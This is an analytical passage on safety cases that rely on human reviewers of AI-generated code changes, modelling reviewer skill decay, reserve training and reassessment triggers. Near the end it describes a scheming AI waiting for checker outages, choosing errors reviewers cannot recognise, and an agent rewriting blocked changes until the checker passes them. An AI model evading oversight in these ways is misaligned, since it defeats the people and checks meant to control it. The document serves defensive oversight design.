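### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

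Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides in each period how much to spend on keeping its reviewers skilled. It can leave them some routine work for practice, which is slow and expensive, or train them separately. It tries to minimise the combined cost of that effort and the harm from missed errors. The automated checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods.

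How much extra skill is worth depends on what the checker already catches. In the model, raising the reviewers' trained capability from 1 unit to 2 has the following effect at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate:

| Situation | Detection with 1 unit | Detection with 2 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker working | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Strongest checker working | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |
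| No checker | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |

With the strongest checker, the organisation gains almost nothing from the extra skill on an ordinary day. The skill would still be very useful during an interruption, but interruptions are much less common than ordinary days. An organisation that weighs costs and benefits will therefore spend less on skill as its checker improves. Gan and Gan prove this for a two-period version of the decision and calculate the results over many periods by computer:

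| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with the checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumed costs and an assumed 15 per cent loss of skill per period. They also describe the worst case, in which the checker fails after working for a long time. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures. The organisation that performs best on ordinary days performs by far the worst when its checker fails, because its reviewers are by then little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 per cent.

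The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. If they bore only 30 per cent of that cost, the organisation with the intermediate checker would catch 23 per cent of errors, instead of 50 per cent, when the checker first failed.

A better checker still helps overall. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of all errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. A safety case that relies on people as the fallback needs the figures for interruptions.

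### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company whose checker fails can start retraining its reviewers that day, but until the training takes effect, they have to make decisions with the skill they already have, which may be fading.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with a requirement of 1 unit of capability. Suppose 10 per cent of capability disappears each period and new training first counts four periods after the checker fails. The reviewers must get through the decision at the moment of failure and the next three on their existing skill. If they start with exactly 1 unit, they have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and fall short every time after the first. To still have 1 unit at the fourth decision, they need a starting stock $K$ that satisfies

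$$0.9^3 K \geq 1, \qquad K \geq \frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372.$$

If a share $q$ of capability remains after each period and training takes $L$ periods to add to capability, the starting capability must be at least $K^*/q^{L-1}$, where $K^*$ is the capability the detection target requires.

The payment company can use the same rule to check its claim that reviewers stop nine errors in ten. Suppose the reviewers actually find 94 per cent of errors without the checker, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If they lose skill at the same rate, they would find 92 per cent at the second decision, 89 per cent at the third and 86 per cent at the fourth. To find at least 90 per cent at all four decisions, they would have to start at about 96 per cent.

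Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If training is due to add 0.2 units one period after the failure in Gan and Gan's example, the reviewers can start with 1.15 units instead of 1.372. The reserve can also be smaller if the interruption is sure to be short, if qualified help can arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps the reviewers in practice. Staff turnover increases the reserve needed, because each trained person who leaves takes some capability with them.

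A company would have to find its own values of $q$ and $L$. The time new reviewers take to become competent is a cautious estimate of $L$. For $q$, Gan and Gan propose repeating the unaided tests, recording how much each person practises and trains in between, and estimating how much of the earlier score carries over. Chance errors in the scores would make skill appear to fade faster than it does, so they score two halves of each test separately and use one half to check the other.

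One proposal is to maintain the reserve by adapting the rules for reactor operators. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the automated checker and take regular unaided tests. Those who fell below the minimum would work under supervision for a while. The reactor rules require a set number of shifts, but the company would instead require enough practice to keep detection at the target.

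### A minimum standard or the lowest expected loss?

The organisation in the model minimises its expected loss, so it gives little weight to unlikely interruptions. A minimum standard requires a certain detection rate during any interruption, however unlikely. Gan and Gan calculate the effect of a 50 per cent minimum. With the weakest and intermediate checkers, the minimum adds nothing to the total cost, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strongest checker, it raises the total cost by about 15 per cent, but that total is still about a third lower than with the intermediate checker.

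A minimum standard also doesn't require anyone to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is useful because a company that has had one serious failure in three years has little basis for an estimate. The expected-loss calculation would also leave an organisation with too little skill in reserve if it assumed a constant error rate when errors are in fact more common while the checker is down, for instance because the same software update disables the checker and introduces bugs.

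The minimum standard is the better choice for a safety case about severe harm. Such a case depends on people stopping a harmful action when needed, and a good average over the days when they weren't needed does not show that they will. Gan and Gan ask only that the safety case state which of the two objectives it adopts.

During an interruption, the organisation can also tell its reviewers to be more suspicious. Accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of safe changes instead of 5 per cent has a large effect:

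| | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at first failure, intermediate checker | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Detection at first failure, strongest checker | 21.5% | 50.6% |
| Trained capability needed for 90% detection | 8.31 | 4.26 |

The payment company handles about 830 changes a month. In a month without the checker, it would hold back about 166 safe changes instead of 42. This could cost much less than keeping twice as much skill in reserve all year. But somebody has to deal with the held changes, and reviewers under pressure to clear the queue may gradually go back to approving them. The company should test its reviewers in this mode before claiming the higher detection rate.

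Very strict targets are still hard to meet. Catching 99 per cent of errors without the checker would take 15.5 units at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 9.8 units at 20 per cent. The first figure is over six times what the reviewers with the intermediate checker have. An organisation that needs to catch 99 per cent of errors would do better to have a second automated checker ready, or to delay the decisions or shut the service down until the first checker works again.

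### Where the model could be wrong

The sums above assume that the reviewers and the checker have independent evidence. A company can test this by scoring the reviewers alone, the checker alone, and both together. In Gan and Gan's example, the reviewers have 2.71 units of $d'^2$ on their own, including the untrained 0.25, and the intermediate checker has 6.25. Together they should have 8.96, which means catching 91 per cent of errors, while the checker alone would catch 80 per cent. If the two together caught only 80 per cent in a test, the safety case should give the reviewers no credit while the checker works. The test would not show whether the reviewers share the checker's blind spots or defer to it. If the combined score fell between 80 and 91 per cent, part of the shortfall could also arise because the checker reports only a pass or a fail, not how close its decision was.

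Regularly testing the checker by itself also helps the company know when it needs the reserve. The reserve helps only once somebody knows that the checker has failed, and a checker can go on approving changes after the software has advanced beyond its ability to check. A drop in its score on new seeded errors can alert the company to this before an accident happens.

The model also assumes that the organisation knows which errors to look for. A reserve of skill at finding currency errors may not protect against other kinds of error, since the experiments with letters and knives suggest that skill transfers poorly.

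The errors in the model also don't respond to the reviewers' weaknesses, whereas a scheming AI system could wait for the checker to fail. In the organisation with the strongest checker, reviewers miss only 8.8 per cent of errors on average, but an attacker who struck at the start of an interruption would get past them 78.5 per cent of the time. A minimum standard helps because it applies at every moment, but it doesn't stop an attacker from choosing a kind of error that the reviewers are bad at finding, or from making so many attempts that one succeeds. Researchers who evaluate AI control already build attacks to see whether safeguards catch them. Gan and Gan suggest giving these attacks to the human auditors as seeded errors, so that a measured detection rate could replace the common assumption that an audit always finds the attack.

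A better checker can make human skill more valuable. For example, a tool that flags a strange pattern without explaining it may be useful only to an expert. If the checker adds more to the $d'^2$ of skilled reviewers than to that of unskilled ones, it complements human skill, and improving it could give the company a reason to train its reviewers more.

People and checkers can also complement each other when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detection is low. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, reviewers with little evidence can hardly ever justify rejecting a change, so each extra piece of evidence helps more than the last. In the model, this happens only while reviewers catch between about 4 and 28 per cent of errors. Gan and Gan show that their main result holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent. It also holds at lower rates if untrained people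 with the working checker would catch at least half the errors. A company that relies on its checker so much that it neglects its reviewers will probably meet this last condition.

### A trial that could settle it

Gan and Gan propose a study to test whether practising less causes people to lose the ability to find errors. An organisation would introduce an automated checker to its teams one after another in random order, a method known as a stepped-wedge trial. Every team would eventually get the checker, but on any given date some would have used it for months and others not at all.

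The researchers would test everyone's unaided detection before the rollout and at intervals once it starts. Between tests, they would record how much checking people did themselves, how much training they had and how much they relied on the checker. They would have to allow for changes over time that affect every team, because more teams have the checker in later months. Randomising groups of neighbouring teams together would limit how much teams with the checker influence those without it. The researchers could also give extra training to some teams, chosen in a second random draw, to see whether it prevents a decline in unaided detection.

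An event like the arrival of new patients at the Polish clinics would affect teams with and without the checker alike, so the researchers would not mistake it for an effect of the checker. The main difficulty is that the trial must be large, because a single test with 100 faulty and 100 clean changes is too imprecise to show the loss expected in one period. A company with six reviewers could not run the trial alone, but a large software company or a group of AI developers could.

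If people still caught as many errors unaided after practising less, their skill would fade more slowly than the model assumes, and a smaller reserve would be enough. If they caught fewer but cheap training restored the skill, companies could rely on automated checkers and pay for the training. If people and checkers missed the same errors, the way the model adds up their evidence would be wrong, and so would any reserve calculated from it.

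## How can the argument be written so that it stays true in use?

Even if the payment company retested its reviewers in November, the safety case would still contain the March figure unless somebody had the job of updating it. Engineers usually write a safety case to get a system approved, and the people who run the system afterwards may never open it. If the case relies on human overseers, it needs to state which facts about them must remain true, who checks those facts, and what the company will do when one stops being true.

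### Why safety cases go out of date

In 2008 the safety engineer Tim Kelly criticised "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that sit unused once they have served their purpose. Feakins and colleagues cite this criticism and suspect that writing on frontier AI has misled outsiders about safety cases by leaving out their upkeep. Their example is a paper by Bowen and colleagues, which treats a safety case as something a developer presents once, after which testing can stop. In established industries, safety evaluation continues after release.

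Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) write in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that design engineers reason about risk. According to research they cite, managers of running plants seldom do, and instead check that people follow the rules and that each barrier against an accident is intact. Some specialists have therefore proposed replacing the safety case with a diagram of barriers once a system is in use. Fenn and colleagues object that people who use such diagrams may not understand how each barrier contributes to safety. A manager at the payment company who knows only that "human review" is a barrier could halve the time for each review and still report that the barrier is in place.

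Safety cases also tend to record statements about people as context or assumptions, which need no evidence. A case written at design time, for example, may deal with operation through a loose reference to "standard operating procedures". A statement such as "reviewers are trained" can therefore stay in the case for years after the training has stopped.

### Making operator training part of the evidence

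Fenn and colleagues propose a separate safety argument for the operating phase. Engineers add an "operational claim point" to each part of the design case whose truth depends on how people run the system. Each point leads to an operational argument with its own claims and evidence. Engineers can add these points to context, such as an operating limit, or to evidence that could lose its value, for instance because new staff are less competent than the old.

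One of their examples is an insulin pump. The design case includes the claim that the pump is safe for routine use and defines routine use for different patients and settings. The operational argument must show that people use the pump this way. In hospitals, the evidence is written procedures and audit reports. For patients at home, it is training materials and records of follow-up checks. These checks take place every three months for children and the newly diagnosed, and every twelve months for established patients. Operator training is therefore part of the evidence, and somebody must check by a set date that it still works.

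The other example is less convincing. An airliner's emergency chutes deploy when a door opens, unless the cabin crew has first set the doors to manual. The operational argument relies on crew training, rehearsal and an independent check on every flight, but its evidence is a training manual and a plan for simulated training. These documents show that the airline teaches the procedure. Results from the rehearsals and a count of chutes deployed by mistake would be better evidence that crews follow it.

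The method would suit AI developers whose customers provide the human oversight. A developer could mark the claim "a qualified person reviews each flagged change", and each customer would have to support it with evidence about its own staff. Fenn and colleagues have so far only illustrated their method. They leave how to find safeguards that could fail together to later work. This matters for overseers because one budget cut could reduce training, practice and second checks at once.

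### Reassessing how people work with the AI

The AI system may change even if its human overseers stay the same. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that wrong assumptions about how people interact with such systems often lead to breakdowns. In their process, a designer or evaluator looks for assumptions about this interaction and documents the conditions under which each holds. Two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, help them judge how well the design lets people anticipate and control the system in a range of scenarios.

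The assessor repeats the process on a schedule to update the evidence, and watches for signs that the argument needs revising sooner. At the payment company, one assumption might be that reviewers can tell from the AI system's explanation which parts of a change it was unsure about. A new model that explains everything confidently would make this false immediately, and an annual review could miss it for months. When reviewers' skill fades, no such event signals it, so the company needs scheduled tests to notice the decline.

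A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim still holds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats these indicators as a way to keep an argument valid over future releases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds alert thresholds and timestamps on the evidence. If the March trial had been recorded with a timestamp and the AI system's version, it would have been obvious in November that the result was two versions old.

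### What the overseers must be able to do

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, sets a demanding standard of competence for operators who take responsibility for an AI system's output in a nuclear plant. They must in a sense be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. They also need to know how AI systems work and fail, how to judge data quality, and how ambiguous language can mislead a model.

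This standard would rule out overseers who only press an approve button. It also creates a difficulty, which Adelard recognises. Some of the greatest benefits may come from tasks that people cannot practicably do, and operators have more trouble detecting failures in those tasks. If nobody at a company can do the task, the safety case probably has to rely on limits on what the AI system may do. Adelard expects companies to reduce a system's autonomy where people would otherwise lack adequate control.

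Adelard also distinguishes noticing that something may be wrong from knowing that there is an error. It considers noticing highly dependent on experience, and wants operators to challenge the system even if the investigation finds no fault. If a seeded-error test records only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who feels uneasy about a change and asks a colleague to look gets no credit. The company should test the two people together and count the reviewer's request as a detection if the colleague finds the error.

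Despite this detail, Adelard provides no test, pass mark or retraining interval. Its subjects for further research include the competences and mindset that operators need. ONR's general expectations on competence therefore remain the main guide when a nuclear company proposes to use AI.

Competent people also need time to respond. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that observing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis can take ten minutes. They recommend assessing boredom as well as heavy workload.

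### An argument for test drivers

Engineers had already worked out a safety case for one kind of AI overseer by 2019. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider the people who sit in self-driving test cars and take over when the automation fails. A credible case, they argue, needs three sub-claims:

- The driver is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
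- The driver deals with failures adequately.
- The automation fails in a way that people can effectively supervise.

The requirement about the automation's failures is unusual, because it makes a property of the machine part of the argument for the human. The rate of failures that nobody handles includes the product of how often the automation fails and how often the driver fails to deal with it. Improving the automation lowers one factor but may raise the other. Some invented figures show what can happen:

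| Dangerous failures per 10,000 hours | Share the driver fails to handle | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 20 | 15% | 3 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

In the middle row, the car has become more dangerous even though the automation is five times better. The automation still fails often enough to cause accidents, but too rarely to keep the driver attentive. Relaxing supervision as the cars improve would make this worse, so a company has to revisit the argument as the failure rate falls. Nobody has measured the whole curve for real drivers, and a company would have to find out where its own cars fall on it.

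An argument of this form would have required Uber to show that a lone operator stayed alert, and Uber could have found the problem in its own recordings before the crash in Tempe. The three sub-claims are not enough for code reviewers. A competent driver who looks up can usually see that the car is heading for a pedestrian, but an attentive programmer may read a harmful change and find nothing wrong with it. An argument for code reviewers therefore needs separate evidence that they are skilled, and that they have kept their skill, since they may go months without using it.

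### A claim tree for the payment company

Suppose the payment company rewrites its safety case in November. Its AI agents now make 20,000 changes a year to the live software, of which two are harmful, down from 20. Reading every change for 20 minutes would take about 6,700 hours a year, so people now review only the 1,000 changes that the automated checker flags. The checker flags 90 per cent of the harmful changes. Flagged changes go live if a reviewer approves them, and the rest go live without review.

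The company decides to tolerate at most one harmful change every two years. To meet that limit, its reviewers must block at least five in six of the harmful changes that the checker flags, or about 83 per cent. Seven claims support this one:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is defined: block four named kinds of harmful change before release | Hazard analysis of the payment software | An incident involves a kind of error not on the list | Gan and Gan |
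| Time and information are sufficient: 20 minutes per change, with the code, its tests and its purpose | Timed trials and review logs | Reviews take six minutes when the queue is long | ONR |
| Authority is real: a reviewer can stop any release | A drill on a deadline day | A reviewer's bonus depends on the number of releases | Ghanem for the drill, Mitchell and colleagues for the bonus |
| Reviewers have shown their skill on seeded errors | 95 of 100 new errors caught, with 5% false alarms | Reviewers recognise planted errors by their style | Gan and Gan |
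| Vigilance in service is adequate | Errors planted in the live queue, scored by time of day | Planting makes errors much more common than they really are | Airport screening |
| The company has assessed dependence on the checker | Audits of unflagged changes, and separate scores for people and checker | Reviewers approve whatever the checker's notes describe as minor | Gan and Gan |
| Reviewers maintain their skill | Logs of reviews done without the checker's notes, and repeated tests | Reviewers practise only on easy changes | Gan and Gan, and the rules for reactor operators |

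The last column shows where the ideas come from. The choice of these seven claims, all the numbers and most of the defeaters are specific to this example.

Some claims remove all the credit for the overseer's competence if they fail. If reviewers don't know what to look for, have no time to look, or cannot stop a release, their skill makes no difference. Authority is easy to overstate, because a company can give someone the right to block a release and then reward them for not using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an AI system should not benefit from approving its output, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

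The detection rate comes from the evidence on skill and vigilance. When the quiet test and the live queue give different results, the company should use the lower one. Even the live result may be too high. If the company plants 50 errors a year among the flagged changes, its reviewers will see about 52 harmful changes a year instead of two, which makes it easier to stay alert. The company could plant fewer errors for each reviewer and run the programme for longer, but it would then take longer to notice a decline.

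Dependence is simpler here than in the company's earlier arrangement, because reviewers see only flagged changes and so get no credit for catching what the checker misses. Every change they see is flagged, so the flag does little to help them decide. They rely on their own skill to find roughly two harmful changes among 1,000.

In Fenn and colleagues' method, the company would place operational claim points on the seeded-error result, because the reviewers may change, and on the queue size and the software versions. A named manager would have to keep the evidence for each one current.

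### Putting numbers through the argument

If reviewers block a share $h$ of the harmful changes that the checker flags, the number that reach the live system each year is

$$2\,(1 - 0.9h).$$

The company's estimate depends heavily on what it assumes about $h$:

| Assumption about the reviewers | $h$ | Harmful changes that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| They block nothing | 0% | 2.00 |
| A test showed 50%, then four periods passed without practice | 39% | 1.30 |
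| A test shows 50% | 50% | 1.10 |
| The company caps their credit at tenfold | 90% | 0.38 |
| A test shows 95% | 95% | 0.29 |
| They never miss | 100% | 0.20 |

In this table, only estimates of 90 per cent or more meet the limit of 0.5 a year. The 39 per cent figure comes from Gan and Gan's reviewers who catch half the errors and have 2.46 units of trained capability. Losing 10 per cent in each of four periods would leave them with $2.46 \times 0.9^4 = 1.61$ units. Adding back the untrained 0.25 gives a $d'$ of $\sqrt{1.86} \approx 1.37$, so they would catch 39 per cent at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A safety case that still contained a 95 per cent claim would understate the number of harmful changes by a factor of more than four.

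Reviewers who really start at 95 per cent can decline for longer before they break the limit. At the same rate of loss, they would catch 85 per cent after four periods, and 0.47 harmful changes a year would get through. After five periods they would catch about 82 per cent, which breaks the limit. The company should retest them no later than the fourth period, and earlier if it is unsure of the rate.

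The bottom row shows that 0.2 harmful changes a year get through even if the reviewers are perfect, because the checker fails to flag one in ten. If an update to the AI system reduced the checker's detection from 90 to 50 per cent, 1.05 a year would get through with reviewers who catch 95 per cent of the harmful changes it flags. This drop would not show up in the reviewers' scores, so the company also needs to keep testing the checker separately.

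The company could also block every flagged change without asking anyone. Again only 0.2 harmful changes would get through each year, fewer than with any real reviewers. So the reviewers' main contribution is to release the roughly 998 safe changes that the checker flags by mistake each year. Blocking all flagged changes permanently would be expensive, but it is a useful fallback while the company has doubts about its reviewers. If retesting the reviewers takes a month, about 83 changes have to wait.

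### When to reopen the case

A safety case needs measurable conditions for reassessment, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends. The payment company could use the five below. Published work supports the reason for concern behind each one, but the thresholds are hypothetical, and the company would have to justify its own.

- The company installs a new model or checker. *Transfer Assurance* warns that retraining a model may invalidate its safety case, because even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects. Here, every new version triggers a test on 100 errors typical of that version.
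- Detection falls below the minimum. The limit of one harmful change every two years requires about 83 per cent, but the company acts at 90 per cent to leave a margin for chance and for the difference between planted and real errors.
- The workload rises. The company acts if the average time available for a flagged change drops below 20 minutes in any week.
- Staff leave. Fenn and colleagues name changes of personnel as a reason why evidence may lose its value. With six reviewers, one departure is enough to trigger a new calculation of the team's detection rate, and a replacement works under supervision until they pass the test.
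- Reviewers get too little unaided practice. Gan and Gan suggest setting the minimum by the detection target. The company starts with ten reviews a month without the checker's notes and raises the number if scores fall.

Counting reviewers is a poor way to track workload because it can miss overload among the people who act on the reviews. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60 per cent and the list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide, rose by only 32 per cent, so their average load grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. The payment company might hire more reviewers while the one engineer who settles difficult cases gets overloaded.

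The length of the checker's outages may deserve a separate condition. Two checkers can be down for the same share of the year, one for an hour at a time and the other for weeks. The company can hold all changes for an hour, but during an outage of several weeks it would probably have to let people review changes unaided, so it needs to know how well they can do that.

Frequent new models could make all this a lot of work. Current practice would require a full new assessment after retraining, but *Transfer Assurance* argues that the effort should be proportional to the size of the change. A company could compare the new version's errors with the old version's and retest its reviewers only on the kinds of error that differ. It could misjudge the size of an update, though, if it looks at how much the developer changed the model rather than how much the errors changed, which is what matters to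 reviewers.

Reopening a case has little effect if the reviewers keep their old credit during the investigation. The company should decide in advance, while nobody is under pressure to release anything, how to handle that period. Here, it would hold every flagged change until the reviewers had passed a new test.

### No credit, capped credit or measured credit

Safety engineers could agree on all seven claims and still disagree about how much credit the reviewers should get. Some would give none, and treat human review as an addition to a system that is already safe enough. Reviewers getting tired, leaving or forgetting cannot make that argument false. It also fits the hierarchy of controls that Johnsen and Park use, in which training and procedures rank fourth of five, below removing the hazard, substituting something safer and engineered controls. The evidence from Claude Code supports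 the same caution, since testers caught about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier had let through. The payment company could adopt this position by blocking all flagged changes.

Its opponents can reply that engineered safeguards have weaknesses too. An AI agent that keeps rewriting a blocked change until it passes is in effect searching for changes that the checker misses. Some harmful changes may be recognisable only to someone who understands the business. A company that claims no credit for its reviewers also gains an excuse not to improve their work, which ONR warns about.

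Other engineers would allow credit up to a fixed limit, such as the tenfold reduction usual for alarms in the chemical industry. An inspector doesn't need to be an expert in human reliability to apply such a limit. The limit guards against overly easy tests and unforeseen causes of failure, and it pushes a company that needs a greater reduction towards engineered safeguards.

Companies may treat a cap as credit they can claim in full, whatever their reviewers achieve. If the payment company's reviewers catch half the flagged errors but the company claims the full tenfold credit, it will report 0.38 harmful changes a year when the real figure is 1.10. The chemical industry's limit also comes from a different task. An alarm tells the operator that something is wrong, and a written procedure often tells them what to do, whereas a code reviewer has to work out whether there is a problem.

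Giving credit in proportion to measured performance avoids that mistake. The credit falls when skill falls, and the company can see how much training would help. For example, raising detection from 50 to 95 per cent would prevent about 0.8 harmful changes a year. A team that does better than tenfold can also claim the higher figure if it has enough evidence.

But scores on planted errors cover only the kinds of error the company thought to plant, and they can be too high even for those, as the airport tests showed. Small teams also produce imprecise scores. If the payment company's reviewers catch 95 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate on such errors could be as low as about 90 per cent. At that rate, the company would expect 0.38 harmful changes a year, the same as under the tenfold cap.

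The company can therefore use both the cap and the measurement. It would claim the lower end of what its tests support, never more than tenfold, and nothing if the reviewers lack time or authority. This protects against optimistic tests and against claiming the full tenfold by default. It does not protect against a model that deliberately chooses errors its reviewers cannot recognise, and for that threat the engineers who would give no credit have the strongest case.
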